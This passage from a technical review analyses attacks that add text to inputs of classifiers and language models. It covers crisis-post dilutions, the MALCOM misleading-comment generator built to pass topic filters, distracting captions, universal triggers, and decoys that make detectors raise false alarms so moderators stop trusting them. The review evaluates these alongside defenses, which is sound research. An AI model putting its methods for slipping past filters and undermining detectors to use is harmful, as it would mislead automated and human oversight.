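| KL divergence, addition from original | 0.05 | 3.26 | 0 upwards |
| KL divergence, original from addition | 0.04 | 2.56 | 0 upwards |
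| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 to 1 (higher is closer) |

Neither alternative distinguishes adding a topic from leaving one out. To capture that distinction, a tester could report the Jensen–Shannon divergence together with the share of the added text that covers topics barely present in the post.

Le and colleagues use cosine similarity in MALCOM, their generator of misleading comments on news articles. Their coherency score for N pairs of articles and comments is:

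T_k = (1/N) Σ [1 − cos(LDA_k(article), LDA_k(comment))]

LDA_k is the topic distribution from a model with k topics. The paper says that a larger score means a more coherent comment, but the printed formula does the opposite, because 1 − cos grows as the distributions move apart. It would give the truck sentence 0.01 and the football sentence 0.92. The reported scores seem to be plain cosines, since inserting words from an article's own topic raised them. Dropping the "1 −" from the formula, or treating lower scores as more coherent, would correct the mismatch.

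To compute MALCOM's score, Le and colleagues train an LDA topic model on whole articles where they have them, which gives it much more text than tweets would. They also average the score over several numbers of topics, chosen so that each article is mostly about a few clear topics. The score therefore depends less on any single number of topics, such as 20.

KL divergence can also compare word frequencies without a topic model, as some spam filters do. With dilutions, the floor would then matter more, because a post and an added sentence share few words and most of the comparison would depend on words that one of them lacks.

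Embedding-based topics are more promising for short texts, since an embedding can place "flooded road" near "bridge down" even if the words never occur together in the training posts. BERTopic groups posts with similar embeddings and picks out each group's characteristic words. It usually puts a post in a single group, so the simplest test is whether the addition falls into the same group as the post. That test can't distinguish slight drift from a complete change of subject.

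A measure by Xin and colleagues could be adapted to give a graded answer. It takes a post's similarity to its assigned topic and subtracts its average similarity to all other topics. For a dilution, the tester would apply the formula to the added text, using the original post's topic as the assigned topic. With invented numbers, a similarity of 0.45 to the damage topic and an average of 0.15 to the others would give the truck sentence a score of 0.30. The football sentence, with 0.10 and 0.18, would score −0.08.

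In a test on 100 pairs of posts and topics, the basic similarity correlated with human ratings at 0.82, and the version with the subtraction at 0.67. The raters judged whether posts fitted topics, not whether added sentences fitted posts, so the adapted measure would need its own test. It would also overlap with embedding-based relevance scores, and if the same encoder produced both, their agreement would add little evidence.

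Large language models can either discover topics or judge whether a text fits a topic. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) reports that neither language models nor traditional topic models are clearly better at discovering topics, because people prefer the language models' output but the results are less stable. To test how well language models judge fit, Hoyle and colleagues gave them the same task as their human raters, and the best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human. Smaller models did less well, and one with 8 billion parameters was generally poor.

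For dilutions, the judge could read several posts from the original post's topic, name the subject, and rate from 1 to 5 how well the added text fits it. A sentence about the football match would get a low rating even if no training post mentioned sport, because the judge doesn't rely on those posts to recognize football. The rating also needs no prior or floor. Hoyle and colleagues ran their tests only on encyclopedia articles and bill summaries, so a tester would first have to compare the judge's ratings of added sentences with those of several people.

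## The trade-off between attack strength and relevance

An attacker who has to keep the added text relevant has fewer texts to choose from. For any method of generating text, let S(r) be the greatest attack strength it can reach when relevance must be at least r:

S(r) = max { strength(a) : relevance(a) ≥ r }

Here a is any addition the method can produce. Raising r can only remove candidates, so the curve S(r), the method's frontier, never rises.

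The curve can be steep or shallow under this definition, which applies to one method at a time. Another method may have a higher curve and can therefore be both stronger and more relevant.

### Turning up the attack

In XMD, a larger λ, the weight on the adversarial loss, makes the additions stronger but less relevant. Verma and colleagues found that relevance dropped quickly as the generation loss had less influence.

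Ramshetty and colleagues give exact figures for XMAI, their word-insertion method. Besides the default of three candidate words for each blank, they tried five and ten, and also tried choosing words only for their effect on CLIP, the model under attack:

| How XMAI chooses words | Retrieval score | Similarity to the original caption |
|---|---|---|
| No words inserted | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| Three candidates (default) | 0.536 | 0.924 |
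| Five candidates | 0.506 | 0.919 |
| Ten candidates | 0.476 | 0.914 |
| Three candidates, only to make CLIP's match worse | 0.499 | 0.917 |
| Three candidates, only to make CLIP's match better | 0.672 | 0.932 |

Each extra candidate is a word to which BERT assigns a lower probability, but it gives XMAI another chance to find one that CLIP handles badly. Going from three candidates to ten lowers the retrieval score by another 0.060 and reduces similarity by only 0.010. Strengthening the attack in this range therefore sacrifices little measured relevance, although the similarity score compares whole captions and so is insensitive to changes of a word or two.

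XMAI also shows that one attack can beat another on both strength and similarity to the original text. CLARE, an attack that uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words, lowered the retrieval score to 0.567 with a similarity of 0.899. XMAI's default setting lowered the score further and had a higher similarity. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is true of an image, each attack was better on one measure. CLARE lowered F1 from 0.791 to 0.618 and XMAI lowered it to 0.625, but XMAI's similarity was 0.873, compared with 0.804 for CLARE.

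### The cost of preserving meaning

For word-swapping attacks, the frontier can be very steep. Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were a little above 3, or "not sure". They then looked for settings that would bring the average up to 4. The result was a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole sentences. They also added a grammar checker and ran the attack again:

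| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% | 76.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% | 87.3 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% | 80.3 |

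The Yelp rating still falls just short of 4, so reaching full agreement there would have reduced attack success slightly more. A few attacks still succeed under these limits. For example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned one negative prediction positive.

The stricter attack succeeds less often almost entirely because it has to preserve meaning. Removing the grammar checker raised its success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset, while removing the minimum similarity between words raised it to between 53% and 87%.

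On short film reviews, Morris and colleagues kept the strict limits but replaced TextFooler's search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising candidates. The success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while the average number of queries to the classifier rose from 27 to 4,432. An attack's higher reported success rate may therefore come from looser limits rather than a better search.

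This makes dilutions hard to compare, because XMD has no minimum relevance. Verma and colleagues report its average relevance and overall F1, so a few off-topic additions could account for a large share of the errors. A tester could check by setting a minimum relevance that readers accept, removing any addition below it while keeping the original text, and recalculating F1.

The fall would probably be smaller than 70 points, because few words can replace "bridge" without changing a sentence's meaning, whereas an attacker can add many different sentences about a broken bridge.

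### Natural and nonsensical triggers

A universal trigger is a fixed phrase that an attacker adds to every input, so it can't be about each input's subject, but it can read like normal English. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured how much weaker the attack becomes when the trigger has to read naturally.

Their generator turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. They gradually changed the numbers to increase the classifier's error, but kept them close to their starting values so that the phrase would stay fluent. They repeated this from 256 starting points and selected a phrase by combining the classifier's accuracy with a language model's estimate of how unnatural the phrase was. They compared this method with an earlier one that searches for damaging words without regard to fluency and produces phrases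 such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

The table gives the classifier's accuracy with eight-word triggers:

| Input | No trigger | Natural trigger | Nonsensical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative film reviews | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Sentence pairs, second follows from first | 89.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence pairs, neutral | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Sentence pairs, contradictory | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

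On film reviews, the natural triggers kept 84% and 93% of the nonsensical triggers' effect, so making the triggers fluent weakened the attack only a little, as preserving grammar did in the word-swapping attack. But people judged only 44% of the texts with a natural trigger to be natural, compared with 23% for the nonsensical ones and 83% for unaltered texts.

One of Song and colleagues' natural triggers is "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". They excluded a list of sentiment words so that the trigger wouldn't change the correct label, but "accident" still has a negative connotation. Even so, readers wouldn't take the trigger as a comment on the film.

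More recent triggers show a similar pattern. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, filtered candidate words by part of speech and penalised improbable word sequences. Their triggers lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy to as low as 4% when flipping positive predictions to negative, and 12% when flipping negative to positive.

### How much each kind of added text lowers F1

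Dilutions have to be relevant as well as fluent. The results that Verma and colleagues report for all their methods don't show relevance costing strength in any simple way. The percentages here come from their F1 scores:

| Added text | F1, crisis posts | Fall | F1, Reddit posts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | | 0.793 | |
| Keywords from the text | 0.736 | none | 0.792 | 0.1% |
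| Keywords from the photo | 0.733 | 0.1% | 0.783 | 1.3% |
| Both sets of keywords | 0.706 | 3.8% | 0.774 | 2.4% |
| Random web address | 0.705 | 4.0% | 0.773 | 2.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.684 | 6.8% | 0.691 | 12.9% |
| Image captions (two models) | 0.673 and 0.666 | 8.3% and 9.3% | 0.651 and 0.671 | 17.9% and 15.4% |
| Text of the post with the most similar photo | 0.642 | 12.5% | 0.665 | 16.1% |
| GPT-2 after training on similar posts | 0.628 | 14.4% | 0.652 | 17.8% |
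| XMD | 0.564 | 23.2% | 0.614 | 22.6% |

Some percentages in the paper's text don't match these scores. The fall for GPT-2 on the crisis posts is stated as 9.6% but works out to 6.8%, and the fall for the trained GPT-2 is stated as 15.1% but works out to 14.4%. The stated falls for XMD, 23.3% and 22.5%, match the scores apart from rounding.

XMD caused about 34 more errors than the trained GPT-2 among the 955 crisis posts and 11 more among the 318 Reddit posts. The trained GPT-2 had no access to the photo and was not trained against the classifier, so text that continues the post in the usual style causes most of the errors.

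Keywords from the text are highly relevant but have almost no effect on the classifier, which is consistent with a trade-off. But among the methods that add whole phrases or sentences to the crisis posts, XMD, the trained GPT-2 and the text of a similar post rank first, second and third in both similarity to the original text and attack strength. On the Reddit posts, XMD again ranks first on both, while the other methods follow no clear order.

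### When relevance and strength rise together

The clearest exception to the trade-off comes from changing one part of XMD. On the crisis posts, adding keywords from the post's text lowered F1 from 0.624 to 0.564 while raising similarity to the text from 0.483 to 0.715. Verma and colleagues found the same pattern on the Reddit posts:

| Version of XMD | F1, Reddit posts | Similarity to the text |
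|---|---|---|
| Photo keywords, no adversarial training | 0.663 | 0.586 |
| Photo keywords, adversarial training | 0.652 | 0.571 |
| Photo and text keywords, adversarial training | 0.614 | 0.795 |

Adversarial training gains a little strength and loses a little relevance, as expected from the frontier. The text keywords change which additions XMD can write, so they shift the whole frontier. Repeated words inflate the gain in similarity, but even if relevance had only stayed level, the keywords would have added strength without the usual loss of relevance.

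Adding the keywords by themselves left F1 unchanged, so they can't be causing the damage directly. The damage probably comes from what the language model writes around them. The model learned to write crisis tweets from text keywords, so with keywords it may produce more convincing tweets that contain more of the words the classifier associates with particular labels. The adversarial training probably used the same kind of keywords and may work better when they are present.

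A less favorable explanation is that text about the same disaster more often changes the correct label, so some of the extra errors are defensible. The text keywords also strengthened the attack less on the Reddit posts (0.038 against 0.060), where such label changes are less likely.

### Whether length explains the effect

XMD's additions are much longer than those of the other methods. To test whether length alone misleads the classifier, Verma and colleagues brought all the additions to about 20 words each by repeating the short ones and cutting the long ones:

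| Added text | Average words | Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the text | 3 | repeated 8 times | 0.736 | 0.726 |
| Keywords from the photo | 3 | repeated 5 times | 0.733 | 0.711 |
| Both sets of keywords | 6 | repeated 4 times | 0.706 | 0.681 |
| Image captions (two models) | 9 | repeated twice | 0.673 and 0.666 | 0.662 and 0.657 |
| GPT-2 after training on crisis posts | 23 | none | 0.628 | 0.628 |
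| XMD with photo keywords, no adversarial training | 36 | cut | 0.643 | 0.649 |
| XMD | 38 | cut | 0.564 | 0.571 |

Cutting XMD's additions almost in half reduced their effect by only 4%. The main methods also kept the same ranking, so XMD's lead doesn't depend on its extra words.

The photo keywords come last, so if Verma and colleagues cut text from the end, they also removed much of the information from the photo. Nearly all the damage could then come from text with little information about the photo, which would make the attack less cross-modal than its name suggests.

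Length could still matter, because even the shortened additions make up more than 60% of the final post, and repeating a keyword eight times isn't a good substitute for eight different words. The captions suggest that shorter additions work less well but still have an effect, since captions of about nine words lowered F1 by 36% and 40% as much as XMD did. "A truck is stuck at the bridge" has seven words, so XMD's results are weak evidence of how often a sentence that short would succeed. Generating additions of 5, 10, 20 and 40 words for the same posts would test the effect of length directly.

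### Relevant text can distract without an attack

Relevance may itself make added text more misleading. *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking questions about an image that can't be answered from its caption. One question is about the colour of a flag in a painting, while the caption explains the Greek myths in the scene. A model first answers from the image alone. If it is right, it answers again with the caption added, and the test measures how often the new answer is wrong.

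The design includes a label check, which the dilution study lacks. Language models first removed questions that the caption could answer or that the image couldn't. Two annotators then checked 250 questions from the dataset, some meant to be answered from the image and others from the caption. They found that 97.6% of the image questions and 96.8% of the caption questions could be answered only from the intended source, so a changed answer is almost always a real error.

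Zhou and colleagues compared the true caption with three other texts of the same length. Averaged over seven open models that process images and text, the share of correct answers that became wrong was:

| Added text | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| The image's own caption | 7.8% |
| The caption of another image of the same type | 5.8% |
| The image's own caption with its words shuffled | 5.6% |
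| Filler with no real content | 3.6% |

Nobody had chosen these captions to mislead a model, yet the true caption caused the most errors in all seven models. Filler caused almost half as many, so part of the effect comes from adding any text at all. A caption for another image of the same type adds 2.2 points to the effect of filler, and the true caption adds another 2.0.

Across the seven models, the true caption made 774 right answers wrong but also corrected 453 wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points. A relevant caption may correct more answers than filler does, so the error rates in the table don't show which text lowers accuracy most.

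Answers were most likely to change when the correct option had led the best wrong one by only a small margin before the caption appeared. In pairs of one answer that changed and one that didn't, the answer that changed had the smaller margin 87% of the time. A fusion classifier may behave in the same way. If it gives the flood post's correct label a probability of 0.45 and another label 0.40, a sentence about a truck can change the prediction with a much smaller shift in probability than if the correct label has 0.95.

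Deliberately misleading captions are more effective. For a separate test, an annotator wrote 125 captions that mention wrong options without answering the question. For a question about what is at the top of a painting, the caption mentions sunny weather, eagles and pigeons, which all appear among the wrong answers. These captions changed 27.4% of the open models' correct answers. The rate was lower for two newer commercial models, at 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. These models answer questions instead of choosing from a fixed set of post labels, so the figures can't predict how they would handle dilutions. The figures do show that recent models still react to topically relevant text that has no bearing on the answer.

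### On-topic and off-topic distractors

Results for text-only language models are more mixed. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one unnecessary sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In a problem about Jeanne's fairground tickets, the sentence might say how far her neighbor rides to the bus station, or give a stranger's shoe size. They varied the topic, names and numbers to produce 58,052 problems.

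With basic prompts, the models gave the right answer under every added sentence for at most 18% of the problems they could originally solve. Their performance depended on how many words the sentence shared with the problem, while the size of its numbers made no notable difference. The models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the 18% figure is out of date. The finding about shared words still matters for XMD, which builds its additions from words in the post.

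Unrelated text can be harmful too. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tested language models on factual questions preceded by an irrelevant sentence about physics, the geography of another country, or a different fact about the country in the question. All three kinds of sentence lowered the models' scores for the correct answer. The damage was greater when the researchers picked the most harmful sentence for each question than when they picked one at random. Some of an attack's strength therefore comes from being able to choose among many sentences, whatever their subject.

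Related text can improve an answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), the language model Llama-3.1-8B's leading completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". When a sentence stating that the main language of Russia is Russian came before the prompt, the leading completions became "Spanish" and related words. Irrelevant sentences and random words slightly lowered the correct answer's score.

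These results are compatible if relevant text can either clarify what kind of answer the question needs, as the sentence about Russia did, or introduce details that point to a competing answer, as the eagles and pigeons did. XMAI's results fit this account, since its extra words could either raise or lower CLIP's retrieval score. In crisis posts, the competing labels all concern the same disasters, so a relevant sentence can easily include words associated with another label.

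### Training can weaken the effect

The strength of an attack that adds text also depends on what the classifier has learned to ignore. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, inserted random sentences into passages that were relevant to a search query. These insertions should never make a passage seem more relevant, but they raised the score in 31.2% of cases for a model that compares embeddings and 21.1% for one that processes the query and passage together.

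Training on passages with inserted sentences reduced these rates to 10.2% and 0.2%. Training on misspelled and rearranged words hardly helped, leaving them at 29.5% and 23.0%. A classifier that has learned to resist altered words may therefore still be vulnerable to added sentences.

The added text in training may need to be difficult as well. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training with strong distractors improved language models' performance on arithmetic problems, including types that differed from the training examples. Zhou and colleagues trained their seven open models partly on captions that pointed to the most tempting wrong answer. Errors caused by the human-written captions fell from 27.4% to 13.6%, with almost no loss of general ability. Telling the models that the caption might be irrelevant didn't help.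 Shi and colleagues found that such an instruction did improve results on arithmetic, perhaps because an unnecessary sentence is easier to identify in an arithmetic problem.

Training on attack examples is only a partial defense. When Arockiaraj and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on their triggers, its accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, about what guessing would achieve with two labels. A fixed trigger is also easier to learn than a dilution that changes with every post.

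## How automatic filters catch off-topic additions

In the tests described so far, the altered text went straight to the classifier. On a real platform, a filter may check the text first, and staying on topic helps an adversary only if it gets more text past that filter. Filters that compare an addition with the text it accompanies date back at least to the early 2000s, when they were used against blog spam.

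### Comparing a comment with its post

Blog spammers posted comments containing links because search engines ranked a site higher if many pages linked to it. They didn't need to persuade readers, so their comments could be about anything. One consisted of a quotation from Douglas Adams and a link to an online pharmacy. In *Blocking Blog Spam with Language Model Disagreement*, Mishne, Carmel and Lempel (2005) used this mismatch in topic to detect spam by measuring the KL divergence between the word frequencies of each comment and those of the post, without a topic model.

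A comment nearly always contains words that the post lacks, which would make the divergence infinite. To prevent this, they mixed each text's word frequencies with those of the web in general, a step called smoothing:

p(word) = 0.9 × p(word in this text) + 0.1 × p(word on the web)

Suppose someone comments "A truck is stuck at the bridge" under the flood post "Bridge on Route 9 is down", and "truck" and "bridge" each account for one in 10,000 words on the web (an invented figure). "Truck" has a smoothed probability of about 0.129 in the comment and 0.00001 in the post, so it adds 1.2 to the divergence. "Bridge" appears in both texts and changes the divergence by only −0.02. The score therefore depends mostly on how many of the comment's words are missing from the post. In a four-word comment, a single missing word this rare would add 2.3.

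Mishne and colleagues set a separate threshold for each post because a fixed one would suit some posts better than others. They assumed that the scores of a post's comments form two overlapping bell curves, one for legitimate comments and one, centered on higher scores, for spam. After fitting the curves, they flagged every comment whose score was more likely to come from the spam curve. Multiplying the threshold by a number above 1 makes the filter more lenient.

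They tested the filter on 50 blog posts with 1,024 comments, of which they had classified 692 as spam and 332 as legitimate by hand:

| Threshold multiplied by | Spam caught | Legitimate comments flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 91% | 36% | 82% |
| 1.00 | 87% | 34% | 80% |
| 1.10 | 87% | 26% | 83% |
| 1.25 | 84% | 23% | 82% |

Calling every comment spam would have been right 68% of the time, and the filter clearly does better than that. But it looks more accurate than it is because Mishne and colleagues report its errors as shares of all comments. The 87 false alarms at a multiplier of 1.10 are 8.5% of all comments but 26% of legitimate ones. In *Applied Text Analytics for Blogs* (Mishne, 2007), which uses the same data, the best smoothing weight was 0.85 instead of 0.9, and it raised overall accuracy only to 83.5%.

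Many of the errors were comments of three or four words, such as "That sounds cool", which give the filter almost nothing to compare. Mishne and colleagues enlarged the sample with text from pages the post linked to. This helped with some short posts but lowered average accuracy by 2% to 5%.

They acknowledge that a spammer could defeat the comparison by writing in the language of the post. But the comment would then differ from the page it links to, and a search engine could detect that comments on many unrelated subjects all lead to the same site. In *Detecting Nepotistic Links by Language Model Disagreement*, Benczúr, Bíró and colleagues (2006) measured the KL divergence between the words around a link and the page it led to, across 31 million German web pages. They then used the suspicious links to calculate a penalty for each page's ranking. Swapping the two texts in the KL formula gave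 worse results. They reported one group of spam sites separately because its pages used simple but consistent shopping language.

A dilution is harder to filter than a blog comment because it has no linked page to reveal its purpose and no set of other comments from which to calculate a threshold. The same person also submits the original words and the addition as a single text, so nothing marks where the addition begins.

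### A generator built to pass the filter

Le and colleagues designed their comment generator, MALCOM, with such filters in mind. It attacks fake-news detectors that use both an article and its readers' comments. Anyone who can comment can therefore influence a detector's decision without changing the article.

MALCOM generates a comment word by word from the article. In training, its attack module pushes the detector's output towards the label the attacker wants. Its style module trains a second model to recognise generated comments while the generator learns to make them harder to recognise. The style module also reduces the statistical distance between the generated comments and the articles' titles. Like the similar term in PETGEN, this distance doesn't compare each comment with its own article. To compensate, MALCOM generates several comments for each article and keeps the one a topic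 model scores as most coherent.

Le and colleagues tested the attack on celebrity news from the fact-checking site GossipCop and on PHEME, a collection of rumours about nine breaking news events. These are the GossipCop results when the attacker knew the detector and wanted it to answer "real":

| Added comment | Topic coherency | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Real comment from a related article | 0.585 | 49.7% |
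| The same comment with a key word replaced | 0.565 | 80.3% |
| The same comment with a key word altered or misspelled | 0.561 | 74.9% |
| The same comment after a fixed phrase on the article's topic | 0.725 | 92.9% |
| MALCOM without the style module | 0.659 | 98.6% |
| MALCOM | 0.730 | 98.1% |

Even without the attack module, MALCOM's comments succeeded 43.4% of the time. The articles had no other comments, which is the easiest case for an attacker. When articles already had comments, MALCOM still succeeded at least 80% of the time with two malicious comments for every five existing ones.

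On GossipCop, the style module raised coherency and barely weakened the attack. It weakened the attack more on PHEME, where success fell from 100% to 96.6%. Against one detector that the attacker had no access to, success fell from 86.5% to 76.0%.

Le and colleagues then put a filter in front of the detector. It removed a comment if a spelling model found more than one suspicious word in it, or if its topic coherency with the article was more than 0.05 below that of the article's own title. If the title scored 0.75, for example, a comment would need at least 0.70. PHEME has no article texts, so they used the titles instead. Taken literally, the rule would compare each title with itself, so the title would score 1 and a comment would need at least 0.95. They don't explain how they dealt with this.

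The filter reduced the success of the replaced-word and altered-word attacks by around 66% and 68%. For MALCOM without the style module, the paper says success fell from nearly perfect to "only 0.64%". This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.64, or 64%, because the tables give success rates as fractions and the paper contrasts this result with the two larger falls. The full version of MALCOM had the highest success rate after filtering on both datasets, but Le and colleagues show that rate only in a chart. Their results therefore support the claim that staying on topic helps text survive a filter, but don't show precisely how much it helps.

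The test also favours MALCOM, because the attacker chooses comments with the same kind of topic score that the filter uses. A filter based on a different measure, such as sentence embeddings, might have removed more of them.

About a third of the real comments failed the spelling check, a higher rate than for MALCOM's generated comments. The real comments also had lower topic coherency, although this comparison is unfair to them because people had written them about other articles. A filter that requires correct spelling and a close match to the article may remove more human comments than generated ones.

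### Why most alarms can be false

How much a false alarm rate matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 comments are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 malicious comments and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged comments, or about 15%, are malicious. In general, if a share b of comments is malicious, the filter catches a share c of them, and it flags a share f of the others:

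share of flagged comments that are malicious = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Published tests usually contain far more malicious text than a platform would receive. The table applies the formula to two of them. The last row is a classifier that Le and colleagues trained to recognise MALCOM's comments from 91 measures of word use:

| Filter | Malicious caught | Legitimate flagged | Flagged comments that are malicious, in an equal mix | The same, if 1% are malicious |
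|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 95% | 15% |
| Blog spam filter, multiplier 1.10 | 87% | 26% | 77% | 3% |
| MALCOM classifier | about 70% | about 30% | 70% | 2% |

If only 1% of comments are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of them will flag many legitimate comments too. For at least half of the flagged comments to be malicious, the filter could flag no more than 0.9% of legitimate ones, and none of these filters is close to meeting that limit.

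The harm from a false alarm depends on what is done with flagged posts. If the filter in the example deleted every flagged post from a stream of disaster reports, it would remove 495 genuine reports along with 90 malicious ones. Those deletions could help an adversary who wanted relief crews to miss damage such as a broken bridge. Having a person review flagged posts avoids that loss, but the reviewer has to read more than six posts for each malicious one.

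A deletion filter can also fail to stop the attack. Le and colleagues estimate that if malicious and human comments started out equal in number, their filter would leave about two malicious comments for every five human ones, and MALCOM would still succeed about 80% of the time.

### When the addition comes from the article itself

A relevance filter works because careless additions score differently from genuine ones. A generator that starts from the article removes much of that difference. Lowering the filter's threshold can still catch more malicious comments, but as the two sets of scores overlap more, each extra catch brings more false alarms.

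In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026) had three language models read a news item and write misleading comments about it. The comments contain invented facts, faulty conclusions or appeals to emotion. For example, one comment on a health bureau's report of no new respiratory cases asks why people still have to wear masks and concludes that the treatment doesn't work or the data is fake. Two annotators checked 540 of these comments, and 90.6% passed as relevant, natural and true to the intended type.

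Tong and colleagues also measured how far each comment's embedding lay from the centre of all the original comments. On average, the three types of malicious comment were only 0.25, 0.32 and 0.35 standard deviations further out than the originals. If the distances in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a filter that flags the most distant 5% of original comments would catch 8% to 10% of the malicious ones. Checking each comment's relevance to its own article might work somewhat better, since this distance only measures how unusual a comment is in general, but they didn't test such a check.

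The comments did serious damage. These are the F1 scores on Weibo16, a set of Chinese social media posts:

| Detector | Original comments | Malicious comments added | Malicious comments added, after training on such comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 | 0.366 | 0.578 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| L-Defense | 0.882 | 0.706 | 0.759 |
| ARG | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.820 |
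| CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |

CogniDir, their own detector, recovers almost completely. It doesn't try to remove the malicious comments. It learns to classify the news correctly with them present, which avoids the problem of false alarms. After each round of training, Tong and colleagues test it on each type of comment and calculate a vulnerability score:

s = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

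Here a is the detector's accuracy on that type, and q is the typical probability (geometric mean) it gives the correct label. Each type's share of the next round's comments is its score plus 1, divided by the sum of that quantity across all three types. The detector therefore gets more practice on the types it handles worst. During training, accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.90 for invented facts, from 0.69 to 0.83 for faulty conclusions and from 0.59 to 0.82 for emotional appeals.

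It isn't clear how much the adaptive part contributes. If q equals a for each type at the start, the scores are 0.47, 0.62 and 0.68, and the shares are 31%, 34% and 35%. Each news item gets six comments, so after rounding it gets two of each type, as it would without adaptation. The weakest type gets a third comment only if its share exceeds the strongest type's by about 17 percentage points. Yet Tong and colleagues report that replacing the scores with random ones lowered F1 on Weibo16 from 0.945 to 0.821, which is hard to explain if rounding usually cancels the adjustment. It is safer to conclude that training on malicious comments helps, since it also improved the five other detectors.

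The same three language models wrote the comments for training and testing, so the detector may have learned to recognize their style. Tong and colleagues found a sign of this when they used only one model for both. On an English dataset, F1 under attack was 0.924 after training, compared with 0.822 on the original comments. With all three models, F1 under attack was 0.812. The team didn't test the detector on comments from a model not used in training, and the English test set has only 55 posts.

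### Checking whether one passage follows from another

When an adversary controls the whole text, a filter can look for a break inside it. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a next-sentence model, which estimates the probability that one passage continues another. Their attack targets not a classifier but a retriever, a program that finds documents to answer a query. It adds text from another document to the one being promoted, then replaces some words with synonyms. In their test on whole documents rather than short passages, this put 35% to 55% of the promoted documents among the top ten results, depending on how low they originally ranked.

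The next-sentence model scored the attacked documents 0.81 on average and natural text 0.82. Wei and colleagues conclude that such checks don't detect the added text. But two groups with nearly equal averages can contain different numbers of low scores, so the averages don't show how many documents a threshold would flag.

Their examples also suggest that the check is weak. In one, a passage about whether noon is 12 am or 12 pm continues with a dictionary entry for the verb "linger", a change of subject that a person would notice. The examples come from a different dataset than the two averages, but the attack works the same way on both. If such documents typically score as high as natural text, the near tie is little evidence of their coherence. The comments in *CogniDir* pose a different problem, because people judged most of them relevant. A better coherence model might catch the dictionary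 entry but would probably not flag those comments.

Wei and colleagues also included a term in the attack that keeps the combined document close to the added one in meaning. They don't report the next-sentence score without that term, so its effect on coherence is unknown.

### False alarms on purpose

An adversary may want the filter to raise false alarms. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, added words to texts so that an attack detector would report tampering while the classifier still gave the right label. A moderator who keeps finding that flagged texts were labeled correctly may stop trusting the detector or turn it off.

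Rusert tested three detectors, each of which makes a small change to the input and observes how the classifier responds. The first removes words one at a time, the second replaces rare words with common synonyms, and the third adds a fixed disturbance. On news articles and film reviews, the attack lowered the detectors' accuracy on originally genuine texts by an average of 39, 62 and 39 percentage points, respectively. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points because the attack rejected any word that would have caused a wrong label.

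Three annotators then saw each text and both programs' answers, and judged whether an attack was under way. Their majority verdict matched the detector for 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary word-swapping attack, and 41% of Rusert's texts. The annotators agreed only moderately, and there were just 40 texts of each kind.

Decoys could add to a moderator's workload. In the base-rate example, if an adversary adds 1,000 decoys to the 10,000 comments and 60% of the decoys set off the filter, false alarms rise from 495 to 1,095. The share of flagged comments that could mislead the classifier falls from 15% to 8%.

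Rusert's proposed defence uses the classifier's confidence to decide whether to accept a detector's alarm. Ordinary attacks tend to make the classifier less confident, but these decoys don't. On news articles, a cutoff of about 0.9 raised the synonym-based detector's accuracy on the decoys from 34.9% to 82.6%, but reduced the share of ordinary attacks it caught from 96.8% to 88.9%. Training a detector on the decoys helped much less, raising one detector's accuracy on new decoys from 11.0% to 16.4%.

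These results show that a false alarm rate measured on ordinary text may no longer apply once an adversary knows the filter is there. All three detectors look for altered words, so the results don't show how easily someone could trigger a topic filter.

### Looking for a mismatch with the photo

When a post includes a photo, a filter can also compare the text with the image. Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* that attacks disturb the usual relationship between image and text embeddings. They measured the shape of a cloud of points, such as its clusters and loops, at different scales. These measures changed steadily in one direction as they added more attacked samples to a set. They used this pattern to build statistical tests for whether a set of samples contains attacks. A platform could use such a test to flag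 a suspicious batch of posts, but would need another method to find the attacked posts within it.

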